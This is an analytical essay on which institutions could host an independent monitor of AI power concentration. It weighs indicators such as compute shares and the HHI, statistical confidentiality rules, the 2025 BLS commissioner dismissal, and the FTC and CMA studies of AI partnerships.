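# Institutions that could host an independent monitor of AI power concentration

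## What the monitor would watch and what it needs from a host

An independent monitor of AI power concentration is a proposed body that would publish regular, checkable measures of how concentrated control over advanced artificial intelligence is becoming. "AI power concentration" covers both that control and the economic, political or coercive power that comes with it. The monitor would observe and report, but it could not fine a company, block a merger or stop a ministry from buying a system, so its effect would depend entirely on other people reading and believing its figures. An existing institution could host the monitor and give it legal status, staff, money and a name. Candidates range from national statistical offices to the organisations that observe elections. Choosing among them requires a fairly exact idea of what the monitor would measure and who would prefer those things not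 to be measured.

### What counts as AI power concentration

Much of the writing on AI power concentration concerns extreme cases. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's problem profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a small number of people can make all the important decisions. Hadshar sees several routes to that future, which can reinforce one another. People might use AI to seize control of an existing institution. A company or country might grow so rich that institutions no longer bind it. Most people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate against it.

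In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. They count a case as extreme only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

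The monitor should track the acquisition of power well before it becomes extreme, whether or not anyone has abused it. If it waited for extreme power and proven abuse, it would publish its first finding too late for anyone to act on it. Under this broader definition, however, a high reading does not prove harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that wide diffusion is not automatically safe either. The outcome depends on accountability, institutional limits, and whether people can contest decisions. A monitor could therefore report shares of power alongside the checks on them and let readers judge.

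Power can gather in AI companies, in governments through their use of AI, and in the ties between the two. It is easiest to see in companies. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, estimated that the AI giants made up roughly 30 to 40 percent of listed market value in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands by the end of 2025 (cited in Hindustan Times, *The small club of AI giants*, 2026). Market value is only a rough measure of AI power, because a share price reflects everything a firm does.

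A government that owns few chips and no leading model may still use AI systems it has bought to watch its citizens or command its weapons. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always needed a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom could turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could make this coalition unnecessary. They apply the same reasoning to company leaders and their boards.

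Ties between states and companies include contracts, investments and dependence. *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*, published by Free Press Journal in July 2026, covered a study warning that Western governments increasingly depend on private AI firms for strategic and security capabilities. Dependence can run in either direction. A company can set terms for an army that cannot replace it, and a government can set terms for a company if it is that company's largest customer. Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of War "a warning shot".

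### Five indicators, and who holds the data

The monitor would measure the power of companies, governments and individuals (the "watched actors"), who hold most of the data. The following are workable indicators, one for each of five areas.

| Area | Indicator | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Each owner's share of the world's AI computing capacity | Chip makers and cloud companies; outsiders estimate |
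| Model access | Months for which a developer uses its most capable model before outsiders can | The developers |
| State contracts | Share of a government's AI spending that goes to its three largest suppliers | Procurement offices; public registers list unclassified awards |
| Surveillance use | Number of police and intelligence agencies that use AI to identify or track people | The agencies, their suppliers and their oversight bodies |
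| Political influence | Yearly spending by AI companies and their owners on lobbying and election campaigns | Lobbying and election-finance registers; the companies |

Outsiders know more about computing power than about the other indicators, but their estimates of it still differ. The research group Epoch AI measures capacity in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Euro.cz's *Ukazatel HDP už není relevantní, myslí si někteří analytici* reports Epoch AI's estimates as about 5 million units for Google, 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.3 million for Meta and 1.1 million for Oracle, with all smaller owners together holding slightly more than Google. On those figures, Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold about 57 percent of the total. Stead and Hobbs put the same three companies at over two-thirds. The estimates may refer to different dates, but a gap of ten points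 on the best-documented indicator suggests that figures for the others need to be treated with caution.

The monitor would also need to track who uses computing power, as well as who owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the most capable models, but according to the Hindustan Times summary, they do not control chips, data centres or cloud platforms and secure computing power through long-term partnerships. A table of owners would therefore show two of the most important developers with almost no computing power. The monitor would need the terms of private contracts to correct the table.

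Outsiders have only the information a company chooses to release about what happens inside it. According to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, Anthropic published figures on its computing use for one week in July 2026, when about 6 percent of the computing power it gave to AI research and development went to safety. More disclosure of this kind would help a monitor, but Anthropic, one of the companies the monitor would watch, chose the week and the categories.

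State contracts and political spending are only partly public. In the United States, USAspending.gov lists federal awards, lobbyists file reports with Congress, and campaigns report to the Federal Election Commission, but classified contracts and many of the donors behind politically active non-profits remain undisclosed. Surveillance is harder to monitor because the agencies that use AI most aggressively have the strongest legal grounds for secrecy, so less data is available where power becomes coercive. This favours a host that has some standing to question a security service, or at least has informants and knows how to protect them.

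### What the Herfindahl-Hirschman index shows

The standard summary of market shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of every company in a market. If four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so mergers raise the index. If the companies with 20 and 10 percent combine, the HHI rises to 3,400. Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

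How concentrated the AI industry appears depends heavily on what one counts. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. Epoch AI estimates, again as reported by Euro.cz, that about 75 percent of AI computing capacity is in the United States and 10 percent is in China.

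| What one counts | Leading shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced semiconductors, by manufacturer | TSMC about 90% | at least 8,100 |
| AI chips sold, by company | Nvidia 83% | at least 6,889 |
| AI computing capacity, by country | United States about 75%, China about 10% | at least 5,700 |
| AI computing capacity, by owner | Google about 26%, Microsoft about 18% | roughly 1,300 |

The monitor should report layer by layer, because the top row alone would alarm people and the bottom row alone would reassure them. The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026) supports this approach. Drawing on interviews and a survey of nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, it finds that chip manufacturing and the training of the largest models remain concentrated, while working alternatives exist elsewhere.

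The HHI's main gap, whichever layer it measures, is that it does not show who directs a government's AI. Suppose a state buys its police systems from the four companies above, so the HHI of its suppliers is 3,000. If the president then takes personal command of every one of those systems, the HHI is still 3,000, though one person now holds a power that a dozen police chiefs used to share. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that the HHI also does not capture an actor's position in a network or the coalitions it belongs to. Four companies that invest in one another and never compete would score the same as four rivals with the same market shares.

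### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a composite index of who holds power over whom in AI, covering governments as well as companies. It follows the political scientist Robert Dahl in treating power as a relation between two actors, A and B, and describes each relation along six dimensions. The first four are A's bases (the resources it can draw on), its means (how it uses them on B), the scope of its power (which of B's actions it can affect) and the degree (how far it changes the probability of each action). The other two are the cost to A of exerting influence and the cost to B of complying.

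In the case of a technology company and a university, the company's bases are money and computing power, and its means are research grants and access to its models. The scope is what the university's researchers work on, and the degree is how much more likely they become to choose topics that suit the company. Repeating this for every pair of actors gives a network of power relations. Kim and colleagues begin with four groups of actors: academia, civil society (including the general public), the technology sector and government. They do not want the index to reach zero, because they suggest that governments should arguably have more power over regulation than companies.

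Kim and colleagues leave the choice of the framework's indicators to a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts work towards agreement through repeated anonymous rounds. Organisers would recruit people from all four groups, first through their own contacts and then by looking for people to fill the gaps. Participants would begin with an open round on whether the approach makes sense. In later rounds they would decide which actors to include, which indicators fit each dimension, where the data would come from and what to do when data are missing. After each round the organisers would circulate a summary of the ideas and the support for each, and participants would revise their answers until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters more than usual on this subject because a charity's representative might defer to a company's engineer in an open meeting.

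The method can handle large panels. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used it with 272 AI experts, who put power centralisation among the five risks with the most severe expected harms over the next five years. But those experts were judging future harm, and getting company staff, officials and campaigners to agree on how to measure their own present power looks considerably harder. Any panellists the monitor watches would also have a motive to prefer an imprecise measure.

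The four groups have a second weakness. If "government" is a single actor, a transfer of control from parliament to the president doesn't change the index, though this is the kind of shift that is most worrying in Hadshar's account of power grabs. Kim and colleagues concede that none of the groups is monolithic and allow for finer divisions, which a monitor would have to use from its first edition.

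The paper discusses a host only briefly. Ideally, it says, the work would sit under an established initiative such as the AI Index, Stanford University's regular report on trends in AI, because that report already has a reputation for trusted data. The paper leaves the Delphi participants to decide who should take the measurements and how often. No results from the Delphi rounds, and no edition of the proposed index containing data, appear to have been published by December 2026.

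### What was running by December 2026

The nearest thing to a working monitor was a public map of the AI industry's relationships, described in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). An automated system searches the web, month by month, for news about 36 developers of large models. A language model then extracts every sale, investment or partnership and adds it to a searchable, regularly updated dataset. The dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and covers about 9,700 organisations and other actors. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources that were no longer available, and one described a settled deal as a proposal.

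The map includes ties between companies and states. US federal agencies and the US military appear well downstream, as buyers. It omits private deals and is less complete further from the 36 developers. Cen and colleagues also calculate an HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. It is highest for computing hardware, at 0.054, or 540 on the usual scale. This figure isn't comparable with Nvidia's 6,889 because it is based on the number of documented relationships, so a small licence counts as much as an enormous chip order. The researchers expect that an HHI based on revenue shares would be higher.

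Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but the evidence is mixed. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, has trended upward since the end of 2023, and so has the share of relationships held by the best-connected tenth of organisations. They also cite a rise in the inverse of the HHI as support, although by their own explanation a higher inverse means a more even spread. These results are compatible, since newcomers can dilute the leaders' shares while widening the gap between the top and the rest, but they do not all show rising concentration. An outside reviewer with a duty to check each release might have caught this.

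The map relies on Google's search engine to find documents and on an OpenAI model to read them, and both companies are among the five best-connected organisations in it. Nothing suggests that either company has interfered, but a permanent monitor should be able to replace both tools.

Several other projects do related work. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes an AI Pluralism Index, which would score AI providers on participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025), which sets out possible indicators for tracking AI adoption in finance and includes a case study on the sector's dependence on AI suppliers. Some websites also publish ratings almost automatically. Asymmetric Intelligence's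 *Concentration Index* rates the concentration of computing power "extreme" and labels all its data "AI-Unverified", and the AI Dominance Monitor uses a language model to score the spread of AI through work, armies, government and media every day. Anyone can now publish a number about AI power at almost no cost, but a host would give legislators and judges a reason to rely on the monitor's figures.

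### Seven tests for a host

The gaps in these projects, together with the obstacles that Hadshar describes, suggest seven tests.

- Mandate is what a host's founding law, charter or resolution allows or obliges it to study. A host that may examine markets but not ministries would produce half a monitor.
- Access to data matters because the decisive facts, about unreleased models, private contracts and police systems, sit with the watched actors. Without some way to compel or persuade them, a host falls back on press reports.
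- Independence from governments matters because a minister who appoints the host's director or clears its publications can soften a finding about the government.
- Independence from AI companies is a separate matter, since grants, free computing power, data licences and job offers can all make a researcher hesitate over an unwelcome figure.
- Durable funding is what turns a single measurement into a trend. Core funding, which a host may spend on any of its work, protects a series better than a grant for one project that ends after two years.
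- Speed matters because AI may progress faster than people can follow. A figure that appears eighteen months late could describe an industry that no longer exists.
- Standing is whether people believe the findings and use them, and a body without powers of enforcement has no other way to affect anything.

### What a host must withstand

Hadshar warns that people in authority who want more power may remove any safeguard that limits them once it becomes inconvenient. A monitor is easy to remove, and no one has to show that its published figures were wrong. A government can amend the host's founding law, dismiss its director, cut its budget or close the register on which an indicator depends. A company can stop sharing data, end a grant, hire away the few people who understand the method, or sue.

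A monitor comes under pressure only once it reports a finding that matters, so decades of undisturbed work are weak evidence that its host can withstand pressure. Better evidence is how the host fared after it published something that a powerful funder or government disliked.

Hadshar does not regard the difficulty as decisive. Almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful today, because they stand to lose if a rival pulls ahead. Other powerful people may therefore resist an attack on a monitor if they notice it in time, so the host needs to be hard to silence quickly and quietly. It should be able to lose any one funder, its director or an official data source and still publish on the announced date. A law or charter that fixes the terms of appointment and the publication calendar would force an attacker to act in the open, and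 outsiders with copies of the data and the method could continue the series. These defences would fail in a takeover that took only weeks, or in a country where people could no longer find out that the monitor had gone.

Hadshar also warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A host with the legal power to demand company records would be building a detailed inventory, inside the state, of who holds which chips and models. The strongest rights to data come from legislation, and the people who write it can turn those powers to other uses. A university or charity is more independent, since no minister can dismiss its director, but chip makers don't have to answer its requests for information.

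## Statistical agencies: the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and its peers

US law requires American companies to answer the economic census, which the US Census Bureau conducts every five years. This power to compel answers makes national statistical agencies obvious candidates to host a monitor. They also publish on dates they announce in advance, and many have done so for decades. The United States has thirteen principal statistical agencies. The Census Bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, surveys businesses as well as people, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Department of Labor, produces the figures on jobs, unemployment and prices. The difficulties are the legal limits on what such agencies can publish and how easily a government can remove their heads.

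### What the official surveys count

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American firms whether they use AI, as part of its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The share that did stayed between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, reporting on a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the latest quarterly figure slightly higher, at just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026. That is close to what firms had predicted six months earlier, when a little over 20 percent said they expected to be using AI by then.

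The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey is easily fast enough, but its question about AI changed in November 2025. Until then, it asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job adverts can answer yes. The change seems to have raised the measured rate of AI use considerably. Using the older question and weighting firms by their number of employees, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated AI use at 11 percent in November 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weighted by employment but used the new wording, and found 32 percent for November 2025 to January 2026. The two calculations may differ in other ways, but AI use can hardly have tripled over one winter. A monitor that has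 to change a definition should run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

Even a perfect adoption figure would be weak evidence of who controls AI. Suppose 21 firms in every 100 use AI. The survey result is 21 percent whether they all rent the same model from one company or each runs its own. The survey also covers only businesses, so it leaves out police forces, armies and intelligence agencies.

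The Census Bureau could learn more about control by asking each firm which company supplies the AI it relies on most, and how long it would take to switch. This looks practical, because the Bureau has already added a supplement on which business functions and which workers' tasks involve AI. Weighted by employment, the answers would show how much of the economy depends on each supplier, but the Bureau would have trouble publishing them.

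### A market too concentrated to publish

US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that would let a reader identify the data a particular business supplied. The bureau's *Data Privacy on Businesses & the Economy* defines disclosure to include information that a reader can deduce. Leaving names out of a table is therefore not enough, and deduction can be very easy in a market with few firms.

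Imagine a market in which the largest firm sells $60 million of a product, the second $30 million and all the others together $10 million. If an agency publishes the total of $100 million, the second firm can subtract its own sales and learn that its rival sold at most $70 million. That is only $10 million above the truth. The p-percent rule, a common test in statistical offices, measures this risk. With T as the total, x₁ as the largest firm's figure and x₂ as the second largest, the agency withholds the total if

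T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The agency chooses p, the closest a competitor may come to the largest firm's true figure, as a percentage of that figure. If p is 20, the threshold in this market is 20 percent of $60 million, or $12 million. The firms other than the two largest sold only $10 million combined, so the agency withholds the market total. If they had sold $15 million, the agency could have published it. Agencies usually keep p secret because a competitor who knew it could narrow the estimate further.

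Under this rule, the agency would have to withhold the totals for two of the AI markets described earlier, AI chips and advanced semiconductors, because they are too concentrated. Both have an HHI above 6,800. Nvidia has 83 percent of AI chip sales, so with p at 20 the threshold is 16.6 percentage points. All other sellers together have 17, and a runner-up with just half a point would bring the remainder below the threshold. Advanced semiconductors fail whatever the runner-up's share, because TSMC has 90 percent. The agency could publish the total for computing capacity, which has an HHI of roughly 1,300. Without Google's 26 percent and Microsoft's 18, the remainder is 56, well above the threshold of 5.2.

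Withholding one figure can also force an agency to withhold others. If a table gives the total for all electronics and a figure for every branch except AI chips, a reader can find the missing number by subtraction, so the agency has to withhold the figure for at least one more branch. Ordinary users lose information as a result. EIG's *A New Threat to Economic Data* describes a hypothetical small county with more than two breweries, where the government withholds the number of brewery workers to protect the firms. Without that figure, a would-be brewer decides that opening another brewery is too risky.

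Agencies used to get round this with noise infusion, which adds random amounts to the data so that readers cannot recover any one firm's true figure. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the method at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes "coarsening" (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. Its stated aim is accuracy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that most of the Bureau's economic indicators already rely on suppression and will not change, but the Bureau is looking for an alternative for County Business Patterns, its detailed local data on businesses. The ban leaves poor options for a concentrated market. For example, grouping AI chips with all other semiconductors would protect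 Nvidia's figure but also hide what the monitor wants to measure.

Publishing ranges is more promising. An agency might be able to state that a market's HHI is above 5,000 without revealing much about any firm's sales. That statement would be alarming, but it would stay the same if the leader's share rose from 75 to 90 percent, and a monitor exists largely to report such changes.

Firms can also consent to publication, and some statistical agencies ask dominant firms to sign waivers allowing it. In the market of 60, 30 and 10, the largest firm's consent would be enough. That firm could subtract its own 60 from the total and conclude that the second-largest firm sold at most 40, but this is a third above the true 30 and so outside the 20 percent limit. Publication would therefore depend on the permission of the market's most powerful company, which could refuse if the trend became embarrassing.

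A statistical agency could use public filings without a company's permission, because confidentiality does not cover what the company has already told its investors. Nvidia, for example, reports its data-centre revenue every quarter. But anyone can add up public filings, so an agency that relied on them would contribute its reputation without using its legal powers. The filings would also leave gaps, because private companies file much less and security services file nothing.

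Only a new law could make an unwilling company disclose its figures. Congress could require the largest AI companies to let a statistical agency publish, by company name, figures for their chips and computing capacity. But other firms and households might then doubt the promise of confidentiality that persuades them to answer surveys, and response rates are already falling. A separate law creating a public register, kept by another body, would be safer, because the statistical agency could use the register like any other public source without breaking that promise.

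### The dismissal of August 2025

On August 1, 2025, the BLS reported that the US economy had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier counts for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The administration claimed that she had made the large revisions to embarrass the president, according to the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics August–November 2025* (2025). The association replied that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and does not see them until shortly before their release.

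The BLS routinely revises its monthly employment figures. Each month it asks a large sample of employers how many people are on their payrolls. Many reply late, so the BLS bases its first estimate on incomplete returns and revises it in each of the next two months as more arrive. It uses a statistical model to account for firms that have just opened or closed. Once a year it adjusts the whole series to match unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all employers. The BLS could avoid most revisions by publishing several months later, but the figures would then be much less useful.

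McEntarfer's deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the agency for the next year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. He then chose Brett Matsumoto, who had joined the BLS as an economist in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on August 7, 2026, and he took office four days later. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) notes that the jobs report published hours before the vote contained the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. It adds that the BLS had reported job losses in several months since the dismissal, and that no evidence of manipulation had emerged.

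The published numbers therefore seem not to have been manipulated. But the agency's capacity to produce them has shrunk, and the decline began long before 2025. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), a review of the federal statistical agencies, calculates that the BLS budget has lost 20.5 percent of its purchasing power since 2009. The agency's workforce fell from 2,321 in 2024 to 1,846 in July 2026, when 12 of its 36 leadership posts were vacant. The response rate of the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate dropped to 64 percent in November 2025, the lowest on record.

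The BLS could not collect household data during the 43-day government shutdown of autumn 2025, so the official US unemployment rate for that October is permanently missing. Short of money, the agency also cut the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. Mint's *US jobs report* (2026), an opinion piece on the October 2026 figures, puts the 90 percent confidence interval for the monthly change in jobs at around 122,000. About half of the year's reports showed changes too small to distinguish from zero. A monitor inside government may be more likely to lose precision year by year than to have its figures altered, and a real change in who controls AI could eventually be mistaken for sampling error.

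Congress has softened the cuts. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested $648 million for the BLS and Congress provided $708.5 million, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The American Statistical Association's *FY27 Statistical Agency Budget Developments* (2026) lists a request of $668 million for 2027 and $716.5 million in the House bill. The Senate's appropriations committee did not release its bill until November 16, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. The administration also proposes to move the BLS into the Department of Commerce, whose secretary signed the order against noise infusion.

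### Argentina and Greece

Argentina's government falsified its inflation statistics. In early 2007 it removed the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute, after she resisted pressure to reveal which shops the institute surveyed. From then until 2015, official inflation was far below the actual rise in consumer prices. The government had a financial motive to understate inflation because it owed interest on bonds linked to the index.

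The best evidence that Argentina understated its inflation came from outside its statistical agency. The economist Alberto Cavallo used software to collect prices from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011, and published the results in 2013. His indexes for Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela stayed close to the official ones, which suggests that online prices are a fair guide to inflation. For Argentina he found inflation of about 20 percent a year, while the official rate was about 8 percent. Over three and a half years at those rates, prices would nearly double while the official index would rise by less than a third.

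The practice continued after it was exposed. In 2011 Argentina's government fined private economists who published their own estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured the country in 2013, and the government introduced a new index in 2014, but before long that index also fell behind private measures. Reliable figures returned only after voters elected a new government, which suspended the index and relaunched it in 2016.

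In Greece, an official was prosecuted over a deficit figure that Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, accepted. Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, became head of the Greek statistical authority in August 2010, after earlier governments had understated the country's deficit for years. In November he raised the figure for 2009 from 13.6 to 15.4 percent of national income. Prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit and so helping to justify austerity. The courts eventually cleared him of that charge, but in 2017 an Athens court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty, because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without letting the authority's board vote on them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair trial.

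Georgiou served his full five-year term, so stronger protection against dismissal would not have helped him. He needed protection from prosecution for a professional judgement made in good faith, and somebody to pay his lawyers. A monitor's director would need both, particularly if the monitor covers the government that appoints the prosecutors.

### The UN principles

The UN Statistical Commission adopted ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. The principles include impartial publication, open methods and strict confidentiality for data about individuals and firms. Under the second principle, agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds.

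Argentina breached the principles when officials overrode professional methods, concealed how they calculated the index and sought confidential information about shops. The Greek conviction is also hard to reconcile with the second principle, since the court punished a chief statistician for refusing to let a board vote on a statistical result. But the principles provide no court, inspector or penalty, and they do not cover how a government appoints or removes a chief statistician or how much money an agency needs. McEntarfer's dismissal over the BLS's results arguably breached none of them, because the agency continued to choose its own methods.

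The ban on noise infusion is a clearer breach. A cabinet secretary decided which statistical methods two agencies may use, and Pierson and colleagues argue that this also seems to undermine the agencies' authority under US law to make such choices. In the department's defence, the order states that it does not override any law, and the Census Bureau says it gave technical guidance on the policy.

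Even a statistical office that complied perfectly and faced no political pressure would not solve the monitor's problem. The sixth principle requires agencies to keep data on individual companies strictly confidential, so the office would have to withhold data on the most concentrated markets.

### Could a government hide a false figure?

Defenders of statistical agencies can reasonably answer fears of political control by pointing out that the BLS commissioner is the only political appointee in an agency of roughly 2,000 (Smith, *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*). Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the BLS would announce it in advance along with the supporting research. To falsify the jobs figures, an appointee would need many of those staff to help and keep quiet, and the false figures would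 have to stay consistent with unemployment insurance records and private payroll companies' published data. The BLS kept publishing unwelcome jobs reports for a year after the dismissal, which suggests that these routines work.

But they depend on staff who can refuse an order and keep their jobs. In June 2026 an executive order made about 8,000 federal employees easier to dismiss. According to Pierson and colleagues, these include some statisticians in the president's budget office and the chief of staff of one statistical agency. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, told Mutikani she feared the government would apply the new rules more widely within the statistical agencies.

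Argentina is the harder case for the defenders, because the falsification there was never well hidden. INDEC's own staff protested and economists knew, yet the false figures continued for almost nine years. Career staff and routine procedures can expose falsification, but someone with power has to act on it.

A false figure about AI would also be easier to hide than a false inflation rate. Cavallo could check the official index because shops display their prices. Outsiders could check an agency's estimate of chip ownership against company accounts and satellite images of data centres, which is one reason to want several producers of the same figures. But they have no similar public source for the number of police forces that use AI to track people, so they would have to trust a figure from the government that runs the police and employs the statisticians.

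## Competition authorities: the American and British studies of AI

A statistical agency can ask a company for figures, but a competition authority can also require the contracts, board papers and emails behind them. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, used this kind of power to examine deals between the largest cloud companies and two leading AI developers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same industry mostly by asking for voluntary help. Either could host a monitor, but competition law covers only part of AI power concentration, and both governments replaced or removed senior people at these authorities in early 2025.

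### Who must answer the FTC, and what it can publish

The FTC's power to study an industry comes from section 6(b) of the 1914 law that created it. Its commissioners vote to send orders to particular companies, which must reply in writing. The law covers any person, partnership or corporation whose business affects commerce, except banks, credit unions and common carriers such as telephone companies. It does not cover government departments, so the FTC could not order the Pentagon or a police force to say which AI systems it uses, but it could ask the companies that sell those systems.

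An order can cover a company's organisation, business, conduct, practices and management, and its relations with other companies and individuals. *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (govinfo) allows the FTC to require answers on oath and to ask for annual reports as well as single ones. The FTC does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. A company that objects can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the order. If a company fails to answer, the FTC sends a notice of default and can go to court. If the company still has not answered thirty days after the notice, it owes a penalty for each further day (FTC 2025).

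The FTC can collect far more than it can publish. It may release information when this serves the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial and financial information. Its staff therefore combine companies' figures or remove company names. Statistical agencies have the same difficulty in markets with few firms, but the FTC has the advantage that it can describe how a contract works without giving the price. It is useful to know, for example, that a developer must offer its new models on its investor's cloud, even without any figures.

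### The study of AI partnerships

The orders of January 2024 went to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. They concerned three partnerships in which a cloud company had invested billions of dollars in a developer that needed its computing power. The FTC asked for the contracts, any side letters and the reasons behind each deal. It also asked how far each company could influence its partner's staffing, prices and product launches, and what senior managers had written about the effects on competition. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024), but they were still providing information in September.

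FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on January 17, 2025. They found that the cloud companies had acquired significant equity or rights to profits, along with shares of their partners' revenue. Some of the companies had recognised in internal documents that a cloud company might one day buy its partner outright. The staff cite press reports that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no voting rights.

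Cloud companies can also influence their partners without votes. At least one had a right to consult with its partner's leaders, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model before offering it on its investor's cloud.

The developers also promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' own cloud services.

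| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff call this "circular spending", and in Google's case the reported commitment is larger than the investment. At least one company had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate, but the internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership. A monitor without the power to demand such documents would probably have had only the public statement.

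The cloud companies learned a lot about developers they also compete with. One could see its partner's weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. At least one partnership placed employees of one company inside the other. FTC staff identify three areas to watch: whether other developers can still get computing power and engineers, how costly it would be for a developer to change cloud provider, and whether this inside information gives the cloud companies an advantage.

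The study's great weakness for a monitor is that readers often cannot tell which company held a particular right. The staff had to black out names, which is why the phrase "at least one" recurs. The FTC had the contracts, but the amounts in the table come from press reports and company statements. The staff also say that they did not attempt a full legal or economic analysis.

The findings dated quickly, as the study's last non-public information came from September 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised, leaving Microsoft with about 27 percent of the new company and a promise from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of cloud services. The FTC does not appear to have updated the study to cover this change. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson had dissented in part when the Commission voted to release the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*), and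 he became chair three days later. By August 2025 the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain, because the new administration's emphasis on AI innovation seemed to be changing the FTC's priorities.

### Britain's general review

The CMA can examine a market informally or formally. For an informal review, section 5 of the Enterprise Act 2002 lets it gather information relevant to its work and keep that information under review. This kind of review has no statutory deadline, and companies do not have to answer. The formal route is a market study, which examines how a whole market works without accusing a particular firm. Once the CMA has opened the study with a formal notice, it can demand documents and call witnesses. Since January 2025 it has been able to fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover for refusing, and to add daily penalties.

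The formal notice also sets two deadlines. Within six months the CMA must say whether it proposes a market investigation, which can end with orders to change a company's conduct or break up the company. It must publish its report on the market study within twelve months.

The CMA chose a general review of foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many tasks. It began the review in May 2023 and published its first report that September, much faster than the FTC. The report set out principles for a competitive market, such as access to computing power and a choice of models. In an April 2024 update, the CMA was more worried. It had mapped more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that these companies could restrict rivals' access to what they need and steer customers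 towards their own AI through products people already use. Partnerships could strengthen the companies' position in both respects.

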